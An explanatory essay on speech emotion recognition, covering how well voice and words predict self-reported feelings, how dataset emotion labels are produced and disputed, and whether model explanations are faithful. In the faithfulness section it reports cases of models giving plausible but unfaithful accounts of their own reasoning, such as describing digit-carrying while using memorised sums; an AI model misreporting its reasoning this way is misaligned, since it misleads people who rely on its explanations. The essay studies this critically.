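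El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost trained an audio model on listeners' ratings of podcasts, then tested it on a separate collection of spoken monologues against both observers' ratings and the speakers' own. They scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if predictions match the ratings in level and spread as well as in order. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Part of the drop may be because observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers rated a whole monologue of about two minutes. Still, a model that seems to predict arousal quite well when tested against listeners' ratings can be almost useless for predicting how activated speakers say they feel.

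### Comparing speakers with themselves

A supervisor who knows a worker may care more about whether something is wrong today than about whether the worker is unhappier than other people. Correlations across strangers mix the two, because a model can score well just by identifying people who are usually content. When Koch used models that drew on both words and voice to predict departures from each Texan student's own typical rating, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.26 for contentment and from 0.24 to 0.13 for sadness.

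Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*. For up to about three months, 289 students at an American university chose emojis to show how they felt and answered spoken prompts such as "Describe a place you like to visit." Students tended to report a better mood on days when their voice was higher and louder than usual. When pitch was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a negative mood were multiplied by 0.78, which would lower an even chance of a negative mood to about 44%. That standard deviation covers all the students' recordings, men's and women's together, so an ordinary change in one student's pitch would shift the odds less.

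Li and colleagues found these associations in the data they analysed, but did not test whether a model could use them to predict the moods of new students, or new moods of the same students. They also matched voice and emoji by calendar day, so the two might be hours apart. One of the affiliations on the paper is Pandora Bio, the company behind the app. The associations may still be real, but it is unclear how useful they would be for prediction.

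Tailoring a model to each speaker should help if people express the same feeling differently. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) let each cue's weight vary across 51 Dutch speakers, then tested the model on further recordings by the same people. The best R² was 0.05 for voice (predicting valence) and 0.10 for words (predicting happiness). An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is higher than the 0.15 in Texas, though the comparison is loose because the people, prompts and rating scales all differ. To get this modest gain, a call centre would also need many recordings from each worker, each with an honest rating of how the worker felt.

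Carlier and colleagues also found that people spoke more loudly when they felt better, and that none of 13 voice measures was reliably linked to felt anger. Their volunteers reported little anger, about 11 on a scale of 100, so the study could easily have missed a link that appears only when people are very angry. But for everyday moods, the reason on the supervisor's screen, "loud and high-pitched", seems to be weak evidence of feeling good, if it is evidence of anything.

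*Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* reports links of similar size in patients with depression undergoing sleep deprivation therapy. More pausing and slower speech went with less positive feeling. The standardised coefficients, which are on a scale much like a correlation's, were −0.17 for pauses and 0.18 for speech rate.

### Could better methods find more in the voice?

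The Texan students had to talk about their feelings, which gave the words an obvious advantage, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Studies that did less to steer speakers toward their feelings support this. Sun, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, analysed snippets of everyday conversation from 185 students who wore a small recorder. Nobody prompted them to speak, and their use of positive and negative emotion words had no significant link with the emotions they reported. In Li's study, the prompts were mostly not about the students' current feelings, and pitch was more strongly linked to daily mood than a score for how positive the words were.

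So words' large lead over voice in Texas probably depends on the prompt. That doesn't mean voice would predict feelings better with a different prompt. Acoustic features also revealed little about happiness in Weidman and colleagues' third study, which used the same recordings as Sun's. If anything, talking about one's feelings should make them easier to hear in the voice.

Phone microphones could also be part of the problem. Volunteers hold different phones at different distances, in kitchens and on buses, and this distorts loudness and voice quality. Even so, the voice measurements from the German phones were good enough to identify a speaker's sex with about 92% accuracy. That is an easy test, though, because men's and women's voices differ far more than contented and discontented voices do.

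Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Self-Reported and Observed Affect from Speech*, collected spontaneous speech through a mobile app in 118 sessions with psychiatric patients and 227 with other users. Scores computed from the sound alone correlated with clinical experts' ratings of the same speech at 0.57 on average, so the recordings must have carried a good deal of audible emotion. But neither the computed scores nor the experts' ratings correlated highly with what the speakers reported feeling. Poor recording quality can't easily explain this difference, since both comparisons used the same recordings.

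Ratings based on one question are noisy, and noise lowers their correlation with both the voice and the words. If half the variation in the contentment ratings were noise, the voice's correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.15 / √0.5, or about 0.21, with perfect ratings. The words' correlation would rise from 0.36 to about 0.51. Noisy ratings may therefore hide some of the information in the voice, but they can't explain why the words predict contentment better, because they lower both correlations by the same factor.

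The speech encoder's results are the strongest reason to think that eGeMAPS underestimates how well the voice predicts feelings. Given only sound, the encoder did about twice as well as the prosodic measures for contentment and nearly three times as well for arousal. It may have picked up changes over time that eGeMAPS's 88 summary numbers miss. But such encoders also capture some of what a person says, as Koch and colleagues point out, so the gain could come from the words. The same doubt applies to audio language models. Running the encoder on the German recordings, in which everyone read from the same set of sentences, would have helped settle this, but privacy rules required the phones to delete the sound.

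How well a speaker's reported feelings can be predicted also depends on the topic. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each passage was to its speaker. In the monologues, predictions of self-reported valence reached 0.8 for the most significant passages and fell close to zero for the least significant. This suggests that people reveal their feelings when they talk about things that matter to them, which a worker looking up an order rarely does. But the 0.8 came from the same language model working from transcripts, so it doesn't show that people reveal their feelings by tone of voice.

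### Is self-report a sound standard?

All these results depend on the assumption that speakers can accurately report how they feel. If they can't, a correlation might be low because their ratings are wrong, even though their voices do reflect their feelings.

One reason to trust speakers' ratings of their own emotions is that only the speaker has direct access to what they feel. *The Language of Well-Being* describes self-report as "far from perfect" but valid for measuring felt emotion. Asking people in the moment also avoids the distortions of memory. In Cheng's study, speakers' answers to related questions were reasonably consistent, with an alpha of 0.73 to 0.84. (This alpha measures consistency between a person's answers, not agreement between annotators.) A model could in principle predict a good deal of the variation in answers this consistent.

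Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, though, as when a person plays down every bad mood. Carlier and colleagues list other weaknesses of experience sampling. Frequent surveys are tiresome and can lead to careless answers, people may give the answer that makes them look good, and thinking about one's emotions ten times a day may change them. The pressure to look good would be acute in a call centre, where a worker who rates a mood for an employer has good reason to choose "content".

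People may also lack words for part of what they feel, or be unaware of it. Discussing Sun's results, The Psychologist, a British magazine, suggests that emotional language may reflect an aspect of emotion that questionnaires miss, perhaps because speakers are unaware of it. The same could be true of the voice. But if researchers used this idea to dismiss every rating that disagreed with the software, no rating could show that the software was wrong. The claim that the voice reveals feelings missed by ratings needs separate evidence, such as a finding that the voice predicts people's later behavior better than their ratings do.

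The doubts are strongest for arousal. In Bänziger and colleagues' acted recordings, a few acoustic cues accounted for nearly all of the successful communication of arousal. In daily life, the voice barely predicts the arousal that people report, and Li and colleagues found no link. They suggest that acted speech may exaggerate the effect, but also that people find arousal hard to report. The Texan ratings support the idea that arousal is hard to report. Students who felt more energetic also tended to feel more content, with a correlation of 0.44, so "energy" may have meant something closer to vitality than to the tense alertness of an anxious worker. A voice could therefore convey arousal as theorists define it without matching the students' energy ratings.

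Outside observers' labels are not an obvious replacement for speakers' own reports. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that people reported during customer-service exchanges with the labels that others gave to their messages, and agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.21. The messages were written, so tone of voice played no part, but the result suggests that a third party's label may not be a reliable record of what a customer felt.

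Agreement can be much higher when speakers judge themselves later. In IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations, some speakers rated their emotions after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues found that these ratings matched observers' ratings fairly well, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. In the monologues, where people rated themselves right after speaking, the figures were −0.04 and 0.30. Acting may explain some of the difference. The replay may also contribute, because speakers who watch themselves see and hear what an observer does, and may partly report how they came across.

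## What do the emotion labels in speech datasets record?

Without speakers' own reports, developers have to train their software on labels from elsewhere, and the source of those labels determines what the output means. If the call-centre software was trained on actors performing anger, "angry" means roughly "resembles a performance of anger", but if it was trained on strangers' judgements of podcasts, it means "strangers would probably call this angry". The supervisor sees the same word in both cases and is likely to read it as "the worker feels angry".

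### How a recording gets its label

The simplest method is to label each recording with the emotion the researchers asked the actor to perform. Livingstone and Russo (2018) did this with 24 professional actors in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, each actor said "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight tones, such as calm, fearful and angry, and performed every tone except neutral at two intensities. Each actor recorded every version twice, giving 60 spoken clips per actor. A clip of an actor trying to sound angry is labelled "angry" even if the performance is unconvincing, so the label records the intended emotion. Livingstone and Russo also collected ten ratings of each recording from a pool of 247 untrained North Americans, but they used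 these to check how well the performances worked, not to label them. EMO-DB, a small German dataset with ten speakers, also uses acted emotion.

In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) rejected this method because an actor who aims for one emotion may not convey it, and because people may perceive the same performance differently. Their ten actors performed scripts and improvised scenes in pairs. The researchers cut the conversations into 10,039 turns, which averaged 4.5 seconds, and had six students at the University of Southern California judge them, with three students judging each turn. The students could choose anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement, neutral or "other", and could tick more than one. A turn got a label if one emotion received more votes than any other, so the labels record the emotion the students perceived rather than the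 one the actor was aiming for.

The students also had more than the voice to go on, because they watched the conversations on video and in order. They could use the actors' faces, the words and everything the pair had said before. Busso and colleagues chose this because context helps people recognise emotion and some emotions, including anger, come across better on video than in sound. But when researchers test audio-only software on IEMOCAP, they compare its answers with judgements that partly reflect what people saw. If a student chose "angry" because of a glare, software that gives the same label "because the voice is loud" matches the student's answer but gives a different reason for it.

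CREMA-D, a collection of short performances by 91 actors, lets researchers avoid this problem. Chou (2024) explains in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* that the dataset's annotators judged the voice alone, the face alone, and both together, which produced three sets of perceived-emotion labels. Many speech studies have still used the labels from voice and face together, or haven't said which set they used.

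MSP-Podcast takes its clips from podcasts about politics, sport, entertainment and other subjects. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports 2,172 speakers and 14,363 annotators. For an early version, the researchers hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, according to *Semi-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition with Ladder Networks* (2019). At least five people judge the perceived emotion in each clip, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026). They pick one main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral and "other", and can add secondary emotions from a list of 17. The clip's category is the main emotion chosen most often, and its arousal, valence and dominance scores are the averages of the annotators' ratings (*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, 2026). These labels also record perceived emotion. The podcasters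 aren't acting out requested emotions, but they are speaking for an audience, and the labels don't separate what they felt from what they wanted listeners to hear.

The speech in *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) is all synthetic, partly because recording real people in pain or shame would invade their privacy. An OpenAI audio model, instructed to perform like an actor auditioning for a film, generated the clips using 11 voices in four languages. The dataset covers 40 emotions and other states, including embarrassment, concentration and sexual lust. Six annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology judged 12,600 clips. For each clip, an annotator saw the name of one emotion and marked it as absent, mild or intense. If the first two annotators both heard the emotion, a third checked the clip.

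These labels record the emotion listeners perceive after a prompt, since there is no speaker whose felt emotion they could record. Someone who sees the word "bitterness" on the screen while hearing a clip may hear bitterness they would never have named unprompted. Psychologists had the same worry about Himba listeners who heard a story about grief before choosing between two sounds.

### How far annotators agree

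*Training Speech Emotion Classifier Without Categorical Annotations* (Shamsi and Tahon, 2022) compares annotator agreement in the two most prominent datasets. It reports a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and 0.23 for MSP-Podcast. By this measure, annotators seem to agree about twice as well on IEMOCAP's acted conversations as on MSP-Podcast's podcast clips. The paper also reports that 25% of IEMOCAP clips and 19.4% of MSP-Podcast clips have no agreed label.

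That impression is mostly an artefact, because Busso and colleagues obtained 0.48 only after merging happiness with excitement, moving fear, disgust and surprise into "other", and leaving out every turn without an agreed label. For all turns and the original list of emotions, their kappa was 0.27, close to the MSP-Podcast figure. In a recent replication, *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four new annotators label 200 IEMOCAP turns and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. The average kappa between pairs was again 0.27. Across their re-annotation of dialogue datasets, at least four of the five opinions agreed in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral.

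In one turn from IEMOCAP, a woman tells a man to guess her news, and he replies, "What?" The three students who labelled his reply each chose a different emotion: happy, surprised or excited. None of these is obviously wrong, so the turn has no agreed label. Agreement was higher for improvised scenes (kappa 0.34) than for scripted ones (0.20), a difference Busso and colleagues attribute to the gradual changes of emotion in the plays.

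EmoNet-Voice reports agreement of 0.14 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently annotators' scores rise and fall together and so isn't directly comparable with kappa. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that the figure reflects the subtlety of 40 fine-grained emotions rather than poor annotation. Annotators do tend to agree less when they choose from a longer list, because they have more ways to differ, but these annotators judged one emotion at a time and still gave inconsistent answers. The clips may really be ambiguous, but then a label from two or three annotators is weak evidence of what the next listener would hear.

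### What happens to the clips without a label

The share of clips without a label depends on the counting rule. A strict majority rule requires more than half the votes, while a plurality rule requires only more votes than any other emotion. Chou gives the example of a clip with two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness, which gets no label under either rule. These are the shares of clips that each rule leaves unlabelled in Chou's versions of the datasets:

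| Dataset | Majority rule | Plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 25% |
| CREMA-D (voice only) | 36% | 9% |
| MSP-Podcast, main emotions | 45% | 20% |
| MSP-Podcast, secondary emotions | 92% | 34% |

So the 19.4% for MSP-Podcast means that one emotion got more votes than any other in about four clips out of five. In many of those clips, that emotion got less than half of the votes.

Researchers usually drop unlabelled clips from the test set as well as the training data. This makes the test easier by removing the clips that people found hardest to judge. Chou measured the effect by testing the same models on different selections of clips. The scores are macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each emotion, then averages across emotions, with 1 as a perfect score. A model trained on CREMA-D's plurality labels scored 0.60 on clips with a strict majority. It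 scored 0.55 when Chou added clips with only a plurality, and 0.39 on those added clips alone. For MSP-Podcast's main emotions, the corresponding scores were 0.26, 0.23 and 0.19. None of these tests included clips with tied votes.

A call centre can't remove ambiguous sentences in the same way, because no listeners have voted on them. Its software has to label every sentence, or at least detect which ones to leave unlabelled. Published scores from filtered tests therefore overestimate how often the software's labels would match listeners' labels in a call centre.

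Chou's solution is to keep every clip and let more than one emotion count as correct. This marking is more generous, so the scores aren't comparable with the ones above, but they can be used to compare training methods. Models trained on all the clips, including disputed ones, did best in 14 of 18 comparisons on the full test set, but in only 7 of 18 on clips with a strict majority. Training on disputed clips seems to improve performance on ambiguous speech but make it somewhat worse on clearer cases.

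Many researchers who test on IEMOCAP apply a conventional second filter, keeping only angry, sad, neutral and happy turns and merging excitement into happiness. That leaves 5,531 of the 10,039 turns. The filter removes frustration, which accounts for about a quarter of the turns with an agreed label and is the emotion that annotators most often confused with anger. In turns whose final label was anger, 17% of the individual judgements were for frustration. Software can therefore do well on the standard test without having to tell angry speakers from frustrated ones, which may be the most important distinction on a customer-service line.

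### What researchers test on

*Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers on speech emotion recognition, mostly from speech conferences, and recorded each paper's stated purpose and data. About 41% of the papers used IEMOCAP, 17% EMO-DB and 9% RAVDESS. For 2016 to 2024, IEMOCAP's share was almost 60%. MSP-Podcast is not among the six datasets used in at least five papers, although it is far larger than IEMOCAP and contains real speech.

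The papers' stated purposes had little to do with the data they used. Sixteen papers gave healthcare as a motivation, almost always mental health, which requires a system to detect what a patient actually feels. Eleven of the 16 tested on speech that was almost entirely acted. Of the other five, three used only their own recordings and two used SUSAS, which contains speech under simulated and real stress. Another 16 papers tested only on IEMOCAP, which contains scripted and improvised scenes. Only two of them mentioned entertainment, the application those scenes most resemble.

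Shared datasets let researchers compare methods directly, a benefit Wong and colleagues acknowledge. A method that gets better at recognising acted anger may well get better at recognising real anger too, but its score on acted speech doesn't measure this. A hospital manager who reads an introduction about depression and then an accuracy figure from drama students could easily assume the figure applies to patients with depression. A sample of 88 papers gives only rough percentages, but the mismatch in the healthcare papers is too large to be sampling error.

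### One set of clips with two sets of labels

Researchers who compare results on acted labels and listeners' labels usually have to use different datasets, with different speakers and microphones. Emozionalmente, the Italian dataset that Giordano and colleagues studied, has both kinds of label for the same clips. Its 431 speakers acted anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality, with 986 clips of each. A pool of 829 listeners gave each clip five votes.

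The most popular vote matched the requested emotion more often than single votes did (79.1% against 66.4%) because pooling corrects many individual misses. The match depended heavily on how far the listeners agreed:

| Votes for the most popular emotion | Clips | Matched the requested emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66% |
| 2 of 5, with no tie | 416 | 48% |
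| Tie for first place | 715 | 60% |

When all five listeners agreed on an emotion, it was always the one the actor had been told to perform. This suggests that unanimity is a good sign of a clear performance, though not of felt emotion. When listeners disagreed, they most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the output of three speech encoders. Some classifiers learned the requested emotion, others the most popular vote, and others the full split of votes. The researchers tested them on 1,380 clips from speakers who were absent from the training data. The best classifier for the requested emotion had an unweighted average recall of 0.825, and the best for the most popular vote had 0.746. (The researchers picked the winners by their test scores, so both figures are a little optimistic.)

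Classifiers scored higher at identifying actors' intentions than at predicting listeners' impressions, but the two scores are based on different labels, and the listeners' labels are less stable. When classifiers tried to predict the most popular vote, their accuracy was 92% on unanimous clips, 48% on ties and 44% on clips where the winner had only two votes. The researchers' program settled ties by choosing whichever emotion came first in its list. A classifier that predicted the votes perfectly but didn't know this rule would still miss about half of the two-way ties, so some of the apparent failure comes from the labels.

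A fairer comparison scores every classifier against the same labels. When scored against the listeners' most popular vote, classifiers trained on the requested emotion averaged 0.739, those trained on the most popular vote 0.731, and those trained on the full split of votes 0.736. Training on listeners' votes gave no advantage in predicting the most popular vote, presumably because that vote matches the requested emotion on most clips. The classifiers also tended to confuse the same pairs of emotions as the listeners.

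### One winner or the whole vote?

The training methods did differ in the probabilities that the classifiers gave to each emotion. Suppose that three of five listeners hear joy in a clip and two hear surprise, so the vote shares are 0.6 and 0.4. One model gives joy a probability of 0.95 and surprise 0.05, while another gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both name joy, so they are equally right by majority vote. The Brier score instead adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the vote shares, and lower is better:

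- For 0.95 and 0.05, it is (0.95 − 0.6)² + (0.05 − 0.4)² = 0.245.
- For 0.55 and 0.45, it is (0.55 − 0.6)² + (0.45 − 0.4)² = 0.005.

A model that gave joy 0.45 and surprise 0.55 would be wrong by majority vote. Yet its Brier score would be 0.045, much better than that of the model that gave joy 0.95. In the Italian experiment, training on the full split of votes instead of the winning label alone lowered the average Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed about the same.

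There are still good reasons to use majority labels. Software that routes calls has to choose one destination for each call, and a single label is easy to act on and score. Voting also limits the damage from careless annotators, whose random clicks count as much as considered judgements when a dataset keeps the full split of votes. Such annotators are common. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of four crowdsourcing platforms where roughly half the participants failed at least one attention check.

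Five votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all possible listeners would hear joy in the clip and the rest surprise, about 32% of five-person panels would choose surprise by majority vote. This is a reason to distrust a label that won by three votes to two. The vote shares are imprecise too, since a five-person panel's share for joy would typically be off by about 22 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22). Keeping the votes therefore preserves the evidence that listeners disagreed but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

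Vote shares don't explain why listeners disagree, either. An even split between anger and sadness could mean that half the listeners heard only anger and half heard only sadness, or that everyone heard both. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines possible reasons for disagreement in annotations of written text. Three assistants labelled the emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One chose a main emotion for 1,593 passages and another for only 184, so much of the apparent disagreement came from unfinished labelling. Elsewhere, annotators differed in how many emotions they were willing to assign to the same text. Speech annotators could differ in the same ways, and neither majority labels nor vote shares would show it.

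On balance, the case for keeping the votes is stronger, because anyone can compute a single label from the votes but not the votes from a label. Giordano and colleagues recommend storing the requested emotion, the vote counts and the counting rule separately. Keeping the votes is especially important when software gives reasons. Someone who reads "Angry, because the voice is loud" wouldn't learn that two listeners in five might disagree that the voice is angry. A system trained on the full votes could show the supervisor that listeners would probably split between anger and frustration, and give reasons why a listener might hear either. But even if 60% of people would hear anger in the worker's sentence, the chance that the worker is angry may not be 60%.

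### Who the annotators are

A perceived-emotion label depends on who judged the recording, and very few people judged IEMOCAP. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) shows that three of the six student judges supplied 93% of the judgements for a large part of the improvised scenes. A system's score for recognising anger in those scenes therefore largely measures how well it matches the judgements of three students at one university.

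The annotators also used the labels at different rates. Chou trained a separate model on each annotator's IEMOCAP labels, using the four standard emotions. One annotator labelled half of all turns happy and 8% neutral, while another labelled 53% neutral. Each judged about 6,000 turns, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences in the turns they received. The first annotator's model recognised 8% of neutral test clips, compared with 81% for the second's. One of these models could therefore label a worker's ordinary, unemotional sentence neutral while the other labelled it emotional. Combining the individual models with models trained on pooled labels gave an unweighted average recall of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for an earlier method that used only majority labels.

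Six of the actors later labelled their own improvised scenes, using the same video and list of emotions as the students. Their choices matched the students' majority label 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the students themselves. That comparison favours the students because their own votes decided the majority, so Busso and Narayanan instead compared each person with everyone else. Adding an actor's labels lowered agreement (kappa) by 0.022 on average, while adding a student's raised it by 0.009. The difference was small, but kappa fell for all six actors. The actors also chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the students, and wrote in words such as "irritation". Busso and Narayanan assume that the actors' labels are closer to what the actors intended to express, and conclude that listeners' labels may not describe that intention accurately.

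Using a large crowd of annotators avoids dependence on a few people, but it creates other problems. The MSP-Podcast team controls quality partly by excluding annotators who persistently disagree with the rest, according to Chou. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove people who hear emotion differently for good reason, such as having grown up with another accent. Niu and colleagues cite evidence that gender, age and race all affect how people perceive emotion. Annotators tend to give labels closer to the speakers' own reports when they know the context, and the order of the samples can also change their judgements.

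The most relevant annotators for the call centre might be its own customers. If it wants to predict how a worker comes across to them, labels from students watching videos or crowdworkers hearing podcasts are only a rough substitute.

### Labels from language models

Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly use labels from language models instead. Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three collections of written text: people's descriptions of their own emotional experiences, tweets, and Reddit comments. For 990 samples on which GPT-4's labels differed from the human ones, they showed both sets of labels to 59 people without saying which was which. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels. By the usual automatic scores, which treat the human labels as correct, GPT-4 did no better than small models trained for the task.

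The result shows that a low score can reflect poor human labels as well as a poor model. But the evaluators were outsiders too, and they were choosing the more plausible label, so their choices don't show that GPT-4 knew what the writers felt. In the collection of personal experiences, each writer had described a time they felt a particular emotion, such as guilt, so an evaluator who preferred GPT-4's answer was overruling the person who had the experience. GPT-4 also received only text, so the study didn't test how well a language model can label a voice.

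Ben Khalifa and colleagues give a language model the more limited job of deciding, for each emotion separately, whether it would be a plausible label for a line of dialogue in context. The model doesn't have to choose one emotion, which suits lines like "What?", where several are reasonable. Its decisions agreed strongly with those of human annotators. But the model can only judge whether a label is plausible, and if it shares training data or weaknesses with the system under test, it may accept that system's mistakes.

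For speech, Schuhmann and colleagues trained their own models on scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, instead of human judgements. On the 12,600 clips with human ratings, the larger of the new models had a correlation of 0.42 with the annotators, compared with 0.35 for Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. A model trained this way can therefore match human ratings better than the model that scored its training data. But the training labels don't record felt or intended emotion, and they record perceived emotion only to the extent that Gemini's scores resemble human ones. Any systematic error in those scores can pass into the new model, and the same risk arises when developers train on machine-written explanations. If the call-centre software had been trained this way, "angry" would be a prediction of how Gemini would score the worker's voice.

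## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it correct?

Once the supervisor knows where the training labels came from, they know what "angry" means, but not whether "because the voice is loud and high-pitched" is a good reason for that label. The reason may have nothing to do with how the software reached its answer, even though most people would accept it because angry people are supposed to sound like that.

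Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. They describe a system in which one part makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains it. The second part learns to write what a person would write, which need not reflect how the first part decided. In the call centre, it would learn that people cite loudness when explaining why a voice sounds angry, and might give that reason even if the first part had used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a lot depends on it, as when a judge reads a program's explanation for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

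Trials with users can't detect unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect how the system decided. So explanations that help supervisors make better decisions are useful but not necessarily faithful.

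Jacovi and Goldberg exclude people's opinions of an explanation from tests of faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels, because a faithful explanation can describe what caused a wrong answer as well as a right one.

### Can anyone measure faithfulness?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that no one has a list of true explanations to compare a model's explanations with. So researchers mostly change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the reason given for "angry" is "because the voice is loud", turning the loudness down should make "angry" less likely.

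Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A faithful model would pass, but so might a model that produces its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to match. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They consider it a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still call it a test of self-consistency.

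*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the older tests. If researchers change one part of the input and the model's output probabilities change, they have learned that the model's reasoning depends on that part in that context. They can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence.

Both sides have a point, because they interpret explanations differently. "Because the voice is loud" could mean only that the label "angry" depends on loudness, which we can test directly by changing the loudness. It could also mean that the software first detected that the voice was loud and then used that to infer anger. Changing the input can't confirm that order. A supervisor who wants to know whether a quieter voice would have avoided the label needs only the first claim.

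Even a claim about dependence can mean more than one thing. Suppose one program answers "angry" if a voice is loud or high-pitched, and another only if it is both. The worker's sentence is both, so each program labels it angry, and each gives the reason "because the voice is loud". There are two obvious ways to test that reason:

- Bring the loudness down to normal and leave the pitch alone. The "or" program still answers "angry", so the reason fails. The "and" program changes its answer, so the reason passes.
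- Bring the pitch down to normal and leave the loudness alone. The "or" program still answers "angry", so loudness was enough and the reason passes. The "and" program changes its answer, so the reason fails.

Researchers measure comprehensiveness by removing the named factor and sufficiency by keeping only that factor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The intended use should guide these choices. If the supervisor plans to tell the worker to speak more softly, the removal test is the relevant one, and for the "or" program that advice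 would be useless.

Shanklin and colleagues use an example from lending to show what can go wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5, each independently. A standard method assigns half of the joint effect, 2 points, to each of the paired factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The notice faithfully divides responsibility for the score, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should check.

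*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for written reasoning. The stated steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. The paper illustrates a missing cause with a language model that added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described only the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

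Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model's own reasoning can be bad. It is clearer to leave soundness out of the definition of faithfulness. If software labels every high-pitched voice angry, "because the voice is high-pitched" faithfully describes its reasoning, even though that reasoning is poor.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input. The call-centre software's reasons might be reliable for clear recordings and unreliable when two people talk at once. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as "an open validation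 problem".

### Four questions about one sentence

Faithfulness is only one of the things the supervisor needs to know about "angry, because the voice is loud and high-pitched". There are four separate questions:

- Accuracy: was the voice loud and high-pitched for this speaker?
- Faithfulness: did loudness and pitch produce the label?
- Support: are loudness and pitch evidence of the target?
- Correctness: does the label match the target?

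Suppose the company defines the target as the emotion most of its customers would hear. The worker's pitch is slightly raised, but the loudness comes entirely from a headset microphone that sits closer to the mouth than usual, and the customer hears an ordinary voice. The software's reason is faithful because it did use loudness and pitch. Loudness is also some evidence that customers will hear anger. But the description is inaccurate and the label is incorrect.

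On another call, the worker is loud and high-pitched, and the customer hears anger. This time the software is an audio language model that based its label on the words "check that again" and then wrote the usual sentence about loudness. The explanation is correct but unfaithful, so the supervisor could listen to the recording, ask the customer, and find nothing wrong. This matters on the next call, when the worker says the same words gently and the software still answers "angry".

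Later the worker finds a parcel that had been missing for a week and says so in a loud, high voice. The software measures the loudness and pitch correctly and bases its label on them. Loudness is still evidence of perceived anger, because customers hear anger more often in loud voices than in quiet ones. But this customer hears delight, so the label is wrong.

Now suppose the company changes the target to what the worker feels. The worker speaks loudly, the software answers "angry" because of the loudness, and the worker says afterwards, "I was furious." The label is correct and the reason is accurate and faithful, but there is little support for inferring anger from loudness, since Carlier and colleagues found no reliable link between loudness and felt anger in everyday speech. Until someone finds one, the supervisor should treat this label as a lucky guess.

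### Which questions need a ground truth about emotion?

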